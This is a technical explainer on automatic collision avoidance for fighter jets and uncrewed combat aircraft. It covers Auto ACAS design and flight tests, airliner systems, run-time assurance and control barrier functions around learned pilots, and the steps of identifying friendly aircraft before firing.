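Other air forces are still adopting the system. On 2 December 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel's defence ministry had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a system that takes control of an F-16 that is about to crash. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) identifies the system as Auto GCAS.

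### How two jets agree on an escape

Sweden and the United States began developing the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS) in 2001. It is hard to predict where a fighter will go, because its pilot may turn at any moment. It is much easier to predict where the jet would go during an automatic escape, because software would fly that escape in a predetermined way. Sundqvist and Persson (2002), in *Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance System for Air Combat Maneuvering*, built their method on this difference. Each aircraft predicts its own escape and claims the space it would need, over and over, in five steps:

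1. The computer in each jet predicts an escape path, as a series of positions with times attached.
2. It claims a margin around that path to allow for the wingspan, errors in navigation and errors in the prediction.
3. It sends the path and the size of the margin to the other aircraft over a data link.
4. Each computer compares the claimed spaces at matching times and picks the escape directions that keep the aircraft furthest apart.
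5. If the spaces are far enough apart, the computer stores the escape and starts again. If they are too close, it flies the escape it stored last.

The computer does not have to search for an escape once the situation is critical, because the stored escape was still safe one cycle earlier. The system also waits until the claimed spaces almost touch, so it activates as late as it safely can and nuisance activations stay rare.

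Messages between the aircraft arrive 0.1 to 0.5 seconds late. The escape maneuver each aircraft transmits therefore begins with 0.3 seconds of predicted normal flight, and every message carries a timestamp. The receiving computer projects the other jet's data forward to the present and compares it with its own current data. Both computers should then reach the same answer and start their escapes at the same time.

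Messages can also fail to arrive, for instance when a banking jet's body blocks the signal between the antennas. To limit the effect of dropouts, the software restricts how far an aircraft may change its planned escape direction as a collision gets closer, so the last message received stays roughly right. The computer that has lost contact also reserves more space for the other jet. Poor navigation increases this margin too, because the aircraft's position is less certain. If a jet loses other sensor data just before an activation, its software continues with its last prediction and a growing margin for four seconds, then shuts down and stops transmitting.

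The Saab team tested the method in simulation, allowing each jet up to 5.5 g and a roll rate of 150 degrees per second.

| Simulated encounter | Distance when the escape began | Length of the escape | Closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on, both at Mach 0.8 | 1,050 m | 2.0 s | 69 m |
| Crossing, both at Mach 0.8 | 770 m | 2.2 s | 44 m |
| Overtaking, Mach 0.8 and Mach 0.6 | 170 m | 1.8 s | 61 m |
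| Both in 9-g turns from Mach 0.8 | 600 m | 1.8 s | 100 m |

When the team repeated these encounters with the paths more than 45 metres apart, the system did not activate. A pilot who kept to the 500-foot minimum for mock combat should therefore never notice it. In June 2002, eight Swedish and American pilots flew 150 runs in linked simulators, some of which recreated real accidents, and the system prevented every collision. The simulated link probably worked better than a real one would, as the flight tests later showed.

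### Two jets closing at 500 metres per second

Suppose two jets fly head-on at 250 metres per second each and need to pass 150 metres apart. If only one of them moves aside, at 5 g or about 49 metres per second squared, it needs √(2 × 150/49), or about 2.5 seconds, so it must start when the other jet is about 1,240 metres away. If both accelerate at 5 g in opposite directions, their paths separate at 98 metres per second squared. They need only about 1.7 seconds and can wait until they are roughly 870 metres apart.

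Cooperation therefore saves about 0.7 seconds, a large part of the time that pilots will tolerate before they call a takeover a nuisance.

The calculation leaves out several delays. A jet has to roll before it can pull sideways, and a quarter turn at 150 degrees per second takes 0.6 seconds, during which the two aircraft close another 300 metres. A link delay of 0.3 seconds adds 150 metres. With both delays included, the cooperative escape has to start at about 1,300 metres. The jet also takes a moment to reach the full 5 g, and position errors require a larger margin.

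In Saab's head-on simulation, at Mach 0.8 and an altitude of 4,000 metres, the two jets had about two seconds left when they began to escape. At a steady 5.5 g each, they could have opened a 69-metre gap in about 1.1 seconds. Rolling and building up g presumably took the other 0.9 seconds.

Kevin Price, a programme manager at AFRL, has said that the data link must update positions at least 20 times a second, and ideally 40, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. and UK Are Developing Collision Avoidance Tech for the F-35* (2025). At 20 updates a second, the two jets get 25 metres closer between messages, compared with 500 metres at one update a second.

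The computer can account for the 25 metres by using the other jet's last known velocity to estimate where it is now. The remaining error comes from any manoeuvre the other pilot has made since the last message. If that pilot suddenly pulls a 9-g turn, the jet will be only about 10 centimetres from its predicted position after a twentieth of a second, but 11 metres away after half a second and 44 metres away after a full second. A fast link is therefore valuable mainly because it can lose several messages in a row before the estimated position becomes badly wrong.

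### Three or more aircraft, and close formation

The number of possible escapes grows quickly with more aircraft. The later version that Turner and colleagues describe has nine manoeuvres. In seven of them, the jet changes its bank by a set angle, between 90 degrees left and 90 degrees right, and pulls 5 g. In the eighth, the "bunt", it pushes its nose down. In the ninth, it holds the manoeuvre the pilot was already flying, which can be the best choice if the other aircraft is moving out of the way.

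If four aircraft each had all nine manoeuvres available, the computers would have to compare 6,561 combinations. The software therefore picks three candidates per aircraft, which leaves 81. It first discards unsuitable manoeuvres, partly by applying rules that pilots already follow. In a nearly head-on encounter, for example, it drops every turn to the left, so both jets break right. It also limits the comparison to the three most threatening aircraft, judged by distance and closing speed.

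Each computer scores the combinations separately, so two jets could settle on different plans. If the computers revised their choices with every new message, delays in the link could leave them with mismatched plans. The designers therefore made the computers choose between manoeuvres only at intervals, while updating the predicted paths continuously. The computers also check that their choices agree before any manoeuvre begins.

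As a final safeguard, the software does not start the escape maneuver if the claimed spaces already overlap when it compares them, because turning is no longer certain to separate the aircraft. An aircraft that first appears at very short range may therefore get no protection.

Close formation needs an exception too, since jets flying wingtip to wingtip would otherwise set the system off constantly. The software turns itself off between aircraft that are close together and approaching each other slowly. In the Saab version, other aircraft treat the formation as a single object and do all of the avoiding. Turning the system off within a formation is sensible for two human pilots who are watching each other, but it leaves little protection if a CCA flying 30 metres from a fighter turns towards it by mistake, because the jets are already much closer than the distance at which the system is designed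 to work.

### The flight tests of 2003

The test team began with simulated targets. A simulator on the ground sent the position and escape path of an imaginary aircraft over the data link, and the real F-16 manoeuvred to avoid it. In July 2003, Lockheed Martin (2003) reported that five pilots had made 287 test runs in six flights. These runs let the team check whether the software chose the right escape and started it at the right time, without risking a collision with another aircraft.

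On 7 August, two real F-16s flew at each other for the first time. One was VISTA (now designated the X-62A), a two-seat F-16 that experimental software can fly with safety pilots aboard. The system activated on every approach that day, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilots test collision-avoidance system*. The team had set a large miss distance and planned to reduce it as confidence grew.

Results across the whole programme were more mixed. Flight International reported 343 successes in 586 attempts, over 32 flights and 72 flying hours. About 59% of the runs against a virtual aircraft succeeded, but only 38% of those between two real ones did. The overall success rate is almost the same as the virtual one, so if both percentages refer to the same 586 attempts, no more than about 30 can have involved two real aircraft, which is much less evidence about real pairs than the total suggests.

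The test team reported that the system always prevented a collision, even in unsuccessful runs, but that it often failed to keep the intended buffer of at least 200 feet and mostly left about 100 feet. That shortfall probably explains many of the unsuccessful runs. Turner and colleagues also report that the data link sometimes failed, the pilots did not always find the manoeuvres acceptable, and the software could not handle very quick changes in the geometry of an encounter. The system sometimes returned control to the pilot with the jet upside down or its nose 30 to 40 degrees below the horizon, so the test team recommended a safer handover.

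The absence of collisions is also weaker evidence than it seems. For safety, the pilots always planned to pass at least 200 feet apart, so they would normally have missed each other even with the system switched off. The tests are therefore better evidence of the timing and direction of the escapes than of how many crashes the system would prevent.

Students at the Air Force Test Pilot School tested the redesigned software in 2013. VISTA made 29 automatic escapes over five missions as it approached an F-16 that held its position. Mowry (2013), in *TPS students ready Auto ACAS for initial testing*, reports that the team kept a 500-foot safety bubble and separated the aircraft in altitude, so nobody's safety depended on the software. The software avoided the threats well, but the pilots did not always agree that it had acted as an average pilot would. For the formation flying tests, the team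 disconnected the software from the controls and only recorded when it would have acted.

### The combined system and the F-35

A jet with both Auto GCAS and Auto ACAS can receive contradictory commands. Auto GCAS might pull the jet up from a hill into the path of another aircraft, while Auto ACAS might steer it away from another aircraft by diving into the hill. AFRL and Lockheed Martin therefore combined them into the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS), which accounts for both the ground and nearby traffic when choosing a manoeuvre.

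AFRL completed successful flight tests of Auto ICAS in 2017, but the data link remained an obstacle. The test aircraft carried theirs in pods that fighters normally use to record training flights, which could not be the permanent solution for technical and logistical reasons. Wetsig's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* reports Burns as saying that the system was ready for service except for an encrypted, high-speed link suited to operational use. Mid-air collisions cause about 24% of F-16 losses. The Pentagon projected that installing Auto ICAS on the F-16 and F-35 would save 18 aircraft, eight pilots and $2.2 billion by 2040.

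Britain shares the cost of the F-35 work, largely to reduce the risk of an F-35 hitting an airliner. By July 2025, the F-35 test fleet was trying a related system called Collision Avoidance Manual Deconfliction. Price, the AFRL manager, said the F-35 programme had nearly dropped the technology from its plans but had instead deferred it from Block 4, the jet's current package of upgrades, without setting a new date.

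The combined system therefore seems to have stalled after a successful test, before entering service. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), a short AFRL summary, lists the awards the system's developers won but no aircraft that carry it in service. As of December 2026, there was no public sign that either the F-16 or the F-35 had received it.

### Whether a CCA has an equivalent

It is unclear from public accounts of the CCA programme whether any of the new jets carries Auto ACAS or a similar system. The manufacturers may well have built their own version, since the jets have been flying in formation with each other and near crewed fighters. But planned separation between aircraft or an observer ready to intervene could also have made those flights acceptable.

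Automatic collision avoidance is suitable in principle for uncrewed aircraft. La Franchi reported early in the programme that Sweden and the United States were developing the algorithms for both crewed and uncrewed aircraft, although NASA had withdrawn from a proposed trial with a Predator drone. Sundqvist and Persson thought any aircraft could use the method if it could predict its escape path five to ten seconds ahead and send the prediction over a data link. To fly the escape automatically, the system would need a connection to the flight controls like the one GA-ASI (2026) gave the Collins mission software on the YFQ-42A, but its commands would need priority over that software's.

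Removing the pilot also changes the three ranked rules. A CCA has no pilot to disturb, so it could begin its escape earlier, without the crewed fighter having to maneuver. In the example of the two jets closing head-on, the CCA would start about 0.7 seconds sooner. This would suit the fighter pilot, provided that the CCA did not interrupt its own task too often to avoid aircraft that were never going to hit it.

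The first rule becomes harder to satisfy when no pilot is aboard. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) includes the pilot's ability to intervene among the "do no harm" requirements for a ground system. A pilot aboard can cancel a mistaken recovery, but an operator in another cockpit would probably learn of a two-second manoeuvre only after it was over. The software on a CCA therefore needs stronger protection against false activations than the same software on an F-16. The problem of building a checked override around a more complicated controller also applies to learned pilots.

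Another difficulty is that Turner and colleagues designed Auto ACAS for training, because most of the Air Force's mid-air collisions happen there, and did not require it to work on operational missions. A CCA will also have to avoid friendly jets in combat, while an enemy is attacking their radios and navigation.

### Why airliner systems do not fit

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, and regulators have accepted a successor, ACAS X. Both warn pilots of nearby traffic and, if the danger grows, tell them what to do, usually to climb or descend at a certain rate. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes these systems as most active in the final minute before a possible collision. Two jets closing at 500 metres per second are 30 kilometres apart at the start of that minute. Fighters in mock combat deliberately spend much of their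 time closer than this, so an airliner's system would warn them almost continuously.

TCAS assumes that both aircraft will hold a constant velocity and that the pilot will take five seconds to respond to an instruction. In a head-on encounter with a closing speed of 500 metres per second, the aircraft would close 2.5 kilometres before the pilot responded. Auto ACAS can complete its whole escape manoeuvre in less than 2.5 seconds.

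ACAS X allows for more uncertainty. Its designers describe an encounter by a few numbers, such as the difference in altitude, the two climb rates and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. For each situation and each possible instruction, they estimate what is likely to happen next. They assign a large penalty to a collision and a small one to every alert or change of advice. A computer then works backwards from the moment of collision to find the instruction with the lowest expected penalty in each situation. The airliner carries the resulting table, and its onboard system looks up the instruction in flight, allowing for sensor errors.

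This calculation assumes that the other aircraft makes random accelerations that average out to zero. That reasonably describes an airliner drifting slightly from a steady course. But a fighter pilot in a hard turn accelerates in the same direction for several seconds, and may do so because an opponent does not expect it. For fighters, the software would need a different model of the other aircraft and probably many more situations in its table.

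In the civil systems, one aircraft chooses its maneuver first and sends the other a simple restriction, such as "do not climb". This takes very little data and lets an older TCAS work with a newer ACAS X. Jets using Auto ACAS instead exchange whole escape paths and look for the best combination, which requires a much faster link but lets them wait longer before maneuvering.

A CCA may well need both kinds of protection. On a long ferry flight through civil airspace, it should avoid airliners early and gently, and versions of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. In a fight, the early warnings would be useless, and the CCA would need something closer to Auto ACAS.

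### Aircraft that do not share their position

Auto ACAS works best when every aircraft sends its escape path. The version that Turner and colleagues describe can also use ordinary position reports from training pods, or tracks from the jet's own radar, but it then has to predict the other aircraft's path itself. It projects a straight line if it has only the velocity, and a continued turn if the data also show that the aircraft is turning hard. The other pilot may do something else, so the uncertainty grows with every tenth of a second.

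The software cannot reserve enough space for everything the other pilot might do. An aircraft that starts a 9-g turn can be about 180 metres from its predicted position after two seconds, while fighters in mock combat may legally be only 150 metres apart. A system that guarded against every possible turn would therefore take control from pilots who were flying correctly, so under the ranked rules its designers have to give up some protection.

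The system also cannot rely on the other aircraft to help. In the worked example, one jet acting alone needs 2.5 seconds rather than the 1.7 needed when both act, not counting the time to roll. If the other pilot sees the danger and happens to turn the same way, even 2.5 seconds may not be enough.

A fighter's radar normally looks forward, but a collision can come from behind or below. Burns wanted a suitable data link because it would protect the jet in every direction. Civil aircraft and fighters do not share the kind of data link Auto ACAS needs. When an F-16 on a training flight collided with a Cessna and killed both people in it, Auto ACAS would probably have received no message from the Cessna.

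In war, even friendly fighters may stop sharing their positions. An enemy can jam the link, or a crew may switch it off because regular transmissions, even encrypted ones, help an enemy find the aircraft. La Franchi reported that the programme's officials were considering a passive sensor that could look in all directions without transmitting. Such a sensor would help a CCA detect a friendly fighter that wasn't sharing its position, but the CCA would still have to estimate where the fighter was going.

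In the earlier example, a fighter dives through a CCA's altitude block to escape a missile. If the fighter is still transmitting, the CCA can predict its path, choose an escape and do most or all of the maneuvering to avoid a collision. If jamming has cut the link and the CCA's radar is pointing elsewhere, the software has no track of the fighter to compare with the CCA's own path. The CCA will fly straight on, and only luck or the fighter pilot seeing it in time will prevent a collision.

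## Safety limits around a learned pilot

The collision avoidance systems on an F-16 work the same way whatever the pilot is thinking, so engineers can put similar protection around a learned pilot, whose decisions are even harder to inspect.

### Why nobody can test every case

A learned pilot is usually a neural network, a long series of simple calculations whose numerical settings, called weights, come from training. It converts measurements such as height, speed and the positions of other aircraft into commands such as a roll rate. Engineers can read every weight. But *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) explains that the weights interact in such complex ways that the network is effectively a black box to its users.

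Engineers also cannot test every situation. Suppose a network takes ten measurements and engineers try only 100 values of each. That makes 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer that checked a million of them every second would need about three million years. Even then, the network might behave unexpectedly between two tested values, and retraining it would change the weights, so the old results might no longer hold. Civil aviation standards allow a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flying hours. Researchers have proved safety properties of some networks, but most networks are too complex for such proofs.

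Run-time assurance is a checked safety layer, simpler than the learned pilot, that sits between the pilot and the aircraft's controls. It monitors the pilot's commands in flight, lets safe ones through, and changes or replaces unsafe ones as the aircraft nears a limit. Engineers then have to prove only that no command from the pilot can push the aircraft past the limit. That proof does not depend on the network, so it still holds after the network is retrained, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial from the Air Force Research Laboratory. Auto GCAS was an early example, with a human pilot instead of a learned one.

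This is another reason to keep a CCA's hard limits on the airframe's side of the connection. Hobbs and Li consider run-time assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, and ASTM F3269-21, a published standard for uncrewed aircraft, already describes how to do it.

The layer enforces only the limits that someone has written down. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticizes existing designs for cars because they mostly protect the vehicle and do not check whether it can still finish its task. A CCA could likewise stay safely inside its airspace until it had too little fuel to finish its mission. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that run-time assurance should add to, not replace, engineers' confidence in the main controller.

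### Switching to a backup controller

The classic form of run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture. A monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to reach a state from which it could no longer avoid breaking a safety limit. If so, a switch transfers control from the learned pilot to a backup controller, which is simple enough for engineers to verify and does little more than fly the aircraft to safety.

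The monitor has to act well before the aircraft reaches a limit. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a wingman must stay at least 30 metres from its leader. A wingman slightly more than 30 metres away obeys the rule, but if it is closing too fast, it will break the rule whatever it does next. Suppose it is 100 metres directly behind the leader and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. It has 70 metres in which to lose its closing speed, so the highest safe closing speed is √(2 × 5 × 70), or about 26 metres per second. If it is closing at 30 metres per second and braking is its only escape, it is already unsafe even though it still obeys the rule.

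Engineers can work out the safe states in advance, but this becomes very difficult for a complicated aircraft. Alternatively, the onboard computer can repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state and check that it stays within the limits. The simulated manoeuvre has to end in a safe state. A jet cannot stop as a car can, so its backup might end in a circle that it can fly for as long as its fuel lasts.

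After a backup takes over, an unlatched system returns control to the learned pilot as soon as the aircraft is safe again. If the network then repeats the command that caused the trouble, control may switch back and forth many times. This switching, called chatter, can wear out the actuators. A latched system, such as Auto GCAS, prevents chatter by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met, but a CCA may then spend longer away from its task and fly a path that its human lead did not expect.

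Wider margins make the monitor less likely to miss a danger, but cause more false alarms and leave the learned pilot less room to manoeuvre. The monitor also depends on its sensors and on a mathematical model of the aircraft. If it shares a faulty altimeter with the learned pilot, both will have the wrong height. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend checks for missing signals and implausible values, so that a navigation fault cannot trigger a recovery towards the ground.

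### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a way to restrict an aircraft more and more as it approaches a limit, without an abrupt switch. Let *x* be the aircraft's state, including its position, attitude and speed. Engineers choose a safety function *h*(*x*) that is positive inside the limit, zero on it and negative beyond it. For an altitude floor, *h* can be the height above the floor. If there are several limits, *h* can be the smallest of their margins, so *h*(*x*) ≥ 0 means the aircraft is within all of them.

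The aim is to keep the aircraft in an invariant set, a group of states that it never leaves once inside. The states with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0 often do not form such a set. For example, a jet in a steep dive 100 feet above the floor has *h* = 100 but will still go through the floor.

A common solution is to restrict how fast *h* may fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

Here *α* is a positive number that the designer chooses. If *h* is the distance to a boundary and *α* is 0.1 per second, the jet may approach at up to 200 metres per second when it is 2,000 metres away, and up to 50 metres per second when it is 500 metres away. At the boundary, it must not move any closer. Many times a second, a safety filter finds the command that meets this condition and differs least from the pilot's command.

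The condition works only if the aircraft can obey it. The rule would let a jet flying straight at the boundary at 200 metres per second continue until it was 2,000 metres away, then require an impossibly sharp turn. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, found another problem in simulation. One of their safety functions used position and velocity but not roll angle. The resulting filter could change speed and pitch but could not roll the aircraft into a turn, so it commanded the jet to stop in mid-air in front of a geofence, a boundary that software must not let the aircraft cross. A function that included the turn rate solved this problem. The filter still did not formally guarantee that its commands would stay within the aircraft's control limits, so the team tuned it to keep them reasonable.

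### The states from which the backup still works

A different approach starts with a backup manoeuvre that the aircraft can certainly fly. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, their account of a filter called Guardrails. The computer simulates the backup for *T* seconds from the current state and finds the smallest margin on the way:

*h*_I(*x*) = min{ *h*_b(state after *T* seconds), smallest *h* between now and *T* }

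The function *h*_b is at least 0 when the aircraft has reached a state from which the backup can keep it safe indefinitely. So *h*_I(*x*) ≥ 0 means that the backup still works from state *x*. The states that pass this test form an invariant set under the backup, so if the manoeuvre works now, it will still work a second after the aircraft starts flying it.

Guardrails then mixes two commands:

*u* = (1 − *λ*) *u*_desired + *λ* *u*_backup, with *λ* = exp(−*β* max(0, *h*))

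The desired command comes from the human or learned pilot, and *h* is now the margin *h*_I from the simulation. *λ* is almost zero far from the limit and reaches 1 when the margin is zero, which gives the backup full control. The designer sets *β*, and a larger value makes the filter act later and more abruptly.

Suppose a pilot commands a roll of 60 degrees per second towards a fence, and the backup commands 30 degrees per second away from it.

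| *βh* | *λ* | Roll rate sent to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 56 degrees per second towards the fence |
| 1 | 0.37 | 27 degrees per second towards the fence |
| 0 | 1 | 30 degrees per second away from the fence |

The two commands cancel out when *λ* is two thirds, which happens when *βh* is about 0.4. If *h* is a time in seconds and *β* is 0.5 per second, the filter has about 5% of the control when the margin is six seconds and 37% when it is two seconds. Blending the commands avoids the jolt of switching between them. It also takes less computation than the usual barrier filters, which require the safety function's derivative with respect to every variable in the aircraft's state.

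### A fence met head-on

The backup manoeuvre in Guardrails is a level turn through 180 degrees. For an aircraft flying at speed *V* with a bank angle *φ*, the radius of a level turn is

*R* = *V*²/(*g* tan *φ*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, the radius is 40,000/(9.81 × 1.73), or about 2.4 kilometres. A jet heading straight at a fence gets closer by one full radius before it is flying parallel to it. The filter must therefore act at least 2.4 kilometres away, which is about 12 seconds of flight. If the jet needs two seconds to roll into the turn, it may cover up to another 400 metres.

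The turn radius increases with the square of the speed. At 200 metres per second, steepening the bank to 75 degrees reduces the radius to 1.1 kilometres but raises the load on the aircraft and anyone aboard from 2 g to almost 4 g.

The angle of approach is just as important. If the jet's path meets the fence at an angle *a*, the jet gets *R*(1 − cos *a*) closer to the fence while it turns away. At 30 degrees, a turn with a 2.4-kilometre radius needs only about 320 metres of room. A filter with a fixed trigger distance of 2.4 kilometres would stop the jet from patrolling near the fence, even on a nearly parallel course. Simulating the turn from the current heading avoids this, but the half-circle takes 37 seconds, and small prediction errors can grow considerably in that time.

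### The X-62A flights of September 2024

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A VISTA with the Air Force Test Pilot School between 9 and 20 September 2024 and published the results in March 2026. To their knowledge, this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. Over five flights and 14 test points, a pilot aboard pushed the jet towards its limits as instructed and, in many cases, tried to break them. The team counted all 14 test points as successes.

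In the altitude test, the filter had to keep the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then to descend through the floor, but the jet stayed within both limits. The value of *λ* never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control, and *λ* fell quickly when the pilot turned back from a limit.

While the pilot pushed against the floor, the jet bobbed gently up and down because *λ* kept rising and falling. The filter also acted earlier than it needed to. A stronger filter would have reduced the bobbing, but it would have taken more control from the pilot, which the team wanted to avoid. Designers of an uncrewed jet could probably accept the stronger setting.

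In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary. The filter banked the jet until it was flying parallel to the fence. The pilot then commanded hard rolls towards the fence for about 25 seconds, but *λ* was close to 1 and the jet did not cross it. Other tests combined the fence with the altitude floor and a limit on g. In one, the pilot repeatedly tried to break these limits for ten minutes without crossing the fence or the floor.

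The g limit was the exception. The filter never commanded less than 0.2 g or more than 4 g, but the measured load sometimes went past these limits by "fractions of a g". The team's model assumed that the jet would approach a commanded load smoothly and never overshoot it, but the real jet did. Guardrails enforced this limit by capping the command, so the overshoots are not evidence against the backup method. They do show that a mathematical guarantee can fail when the real aircraft differs from the model. A slightly lower cap would have been an easy fix.

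The model also treated the jet as a single point, ignored wind and left airspeed out of the filter's control. In some tests the jet lost speed rapidly, and the team suggests adding limits on pitch and on angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Without these limits, a filter could in principle keep a jet above its altitude floor and inside its fence while the jet slowed towards a stall.

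A human supplied all the commands that Guardrails corrected in these flights, although learned pilots have flown the X-62A in other tests. The flights did not test avoiding other aircraft, which the team lists as future work. The proof applies to commands from any source, and a test pilot trying to break the limits is a demanding test. But software can reverse its commands many times a second, which could expose behaviour that the simplified model leaves out.

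Molnar and colleagues had already tried the missing combination in simulation. A neural network trained by trial and error flew a detailed model of the X-62A towards another aircraft, and their filter steered it away. The result was encouraging because they had designed the filter with a much simpler model. Still, the network only had to hold a set height, heading and speed, so it tested the filter far less than a learned pilot in a dogfight would.

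### When the limit is another aircraft

For two aircraft, *h* can be the square of the distance between them minus the square of the minimum allowed distance. It now changes with the movements of both aircraft, but the filter controls only one. Errors in the other jet's predicted position also grow with time. If the filter's estimate of that jet's velocity is off by 10 metres per second, the predicted position will be off by 120 metres after a 12-second turn.

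The designer of a safety filter has to assume something about what the other aircraft will do. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of filter. In the cooperative kind, each aircraft's computer solves the same problem to find commands for both aircraft, then carries out its own. The aircraft can then pass fairly close to each other, but both computers need the same positions and the same two intended commands. The other kind is designed for the most dangerous move the second aircraft can make. It needs no agreement between the aircraft, but it is far too cautious for close formation. A filter that required two seconds of warning would never let a CCA fly 30 metres from a fighter, because the fighter could close that gap in 1.3 seconds.

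*A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety function as the time, in seconds, that another aircraft would need to reach a given aircraft if it tried to, minus a minimum time. In one simulation, eight aircraft with roughly fighter-like performance repeatedly crossed a sphere 7.5 kilometres wide while random disturbances affected their motion. Any approach to within 200 metres counted as a collision.

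| Filter | Collisions per 100 seconds | Average time between collisions | Waypoints reached per aircraft per 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.170 | 10 minutes | 2.19 |
| Based on distance | 0.034 | 49 minutes | 0.68 |
| Based on time | 0.012 | 2.3 hours | 1.99 |

The time-based filter was the safest of the three and hardly slowed the aircraft. It still allowed one collision every 2.3 hours, which would be unacceptable in a real fleet, although the airspace was extremely crowded. Under barrier theory, there are no collisions as long as the filter can always find a safe command. But limits on turning and acceleration, together with the disturbances, sometimes leave no safe command.

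The filter also contains a neural network, because the exact time to collision takes too long to calculate in flight. For threats less than 30 seconds away, the network's average error was below 1.5 seconds. Barthel Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical guarantee does not cover this approximation. They suggest training the network never to overestimate the time, which would restore a guarantee against the style of pursuit that the designers assumed. Somebody would then have to prove that it never does, so the safety layer would still require verifying a neural network, though one that is much smaller than a learned pilot and estimates only one number.

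### Two filters reacting to each other

If both aircraft carry filters, each can limit its own movement to no more than half of the permitted decrease in *h*, so that together they stay within the limit. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Opinion Dynamics into Safety Control for Decentralized Airplane Encounter Resolution*, studied how this can fail without a collision. Suppose two aeroplanes on crossing paths dodge in mirror-image directions, one to its left and the other to its right. Each blocks the other's way, and they end up flying side by side, unable to cross. In theory they keep their distance, but the longer they fly this way, the more likely a gust or a sensor error is to cause a near miss.

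Auto ACAS avoids such mismatches by exchanging escape paths over a data link. Qi and colleagues developed a method that needs neither a link nor agreed rules, since links can fail and two aircraft may follow different rules. Their software gives each aeroplane a numerical preference for passing on one side and adjusts it in response to the other's movements until both choose compatible sides. They proved that this works for two aeroplanes flying level at constant speed, which fighters rarely do for long.

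Splitting responsibility for separation equally is not always best. In a study of road vehicles, *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) puts the responsibility on the vehicle approaching the other, such as the rear car in a line of traffic. It also finds that shares calculated separately do not add up exactly when both vehicles change course during the same time step, so the filter has to allow for the difference. *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) has neighbouring vehicles hold an automatic auction to decide which of them enforces each separation limit. This reduces the computation each vehicle has to do, but a CCA would need a dependable link to take part.

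None of these divisions of responsibility suits a crewed fighter without a filter, because its pilot has not agreed to do half of the avoiding. A CCA near such a fighter should probably do all of the avoiding.

### When the limits conflict

Three aircraft can be in danger even when each pair would be safe on its own. Choi and colleagues simulated three air taxis, each of which could avoid either of the others if only those two met. When all three met, turning away from one neighbour took an aircraft towards the other, and they broke the minimum separation. Control engineers call a region where this can happen a "leaky corner". Finding such a region exactly requires analysing all three aircraft together, and the calculation grows rapidly with each added aircraft.

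The team's filter deals with the most urgent neighbour first. The team also calculated the distance beyond which a neighbour cannot cause a conflict whatever it does, which is about 4,600 feet for air taxis that must stay 2,200 feet apart. An aircraft can avoid conflict if no more than one neighbour is inside that distance, though its neighbours may not all be able to avoid each other. Four CCAs in formation with a fighter would always break this condition, and at jet speeds the distance would probably be much greater.

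Choi and colleagues therefore trained the learned controller to stay out of crowds by penalising it for approaching when several neighbours were nearby. This training reduced conflicts, but relying on it weakens the main argument for run-time assurance. If the filter is reliable only when the learned pilot avoids certain situations, engineers need evidence about the learned pilot as well.

When no command can satisfy every limit, the filter has to relax one of them. *Decentralized CBF-based Safety Filters for Collision Avoidance of Cooperative Missile Systems* (Autenrieb and Spiller, 2025) gives priority to the most critical neighbours and relaxes the other limits as little as possible. In its simulations, the missiles did not collide. For a CCA caught between a fighter, the ground and the edge of its airspace, crossing the edge seems sensible unless another flight is using the airspace on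 the other side. A ranking that engineers fix before takeoff can account for that traffic only if the aircraft has current information about who is there.

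## Identifying friends before a weapon is fired

Several checks between the first detection and the shot should prevent a CCA from firing a missile at a friendly aircraft. A filter that keeps the CCA clear of friendly aircraft does not prevent such a shot.

### From detection to fire

A single radar detection shows only that something is there. Software joins successive detections into a track, and a crew or a computer then labels the track friendly, hostile or unknown. Rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may fire, determine how much evidence the shooter needs.

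| Step | If the input is missing | If the input is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Track | Nobody can identify the aircraft, and it may appear so late that only seconds remain | Two aircraft that pass close together may swap labels |
| IFF question and answer | A friend looks the same as an enemy | Software may attach a friend's reply to an enemy's track, which protects the enemy and exposes the friend |
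| Position report over the data link | The friend's symbol vanishes or stays where it last was | The display marks empty air as friendly and leaves the real aircraft unexplained |
| Flight behaviour | The crew has no clue to what the aircraft intends | A friend flying home can look like an attacker |
| Visual check | The crew has to rely on the electronic steps | A pilot may mistake one type of aircraft for another |
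| Rules of engagement | Crews decide for themselves how much evidence is enough | Rules that allow fire at anything unidentified turn every earlier fault into a possible shot |
| Decision | Nobody fires, which protects friends but may let an enemy shoot first | A missile is in the air, and someone has seconds to stop it |

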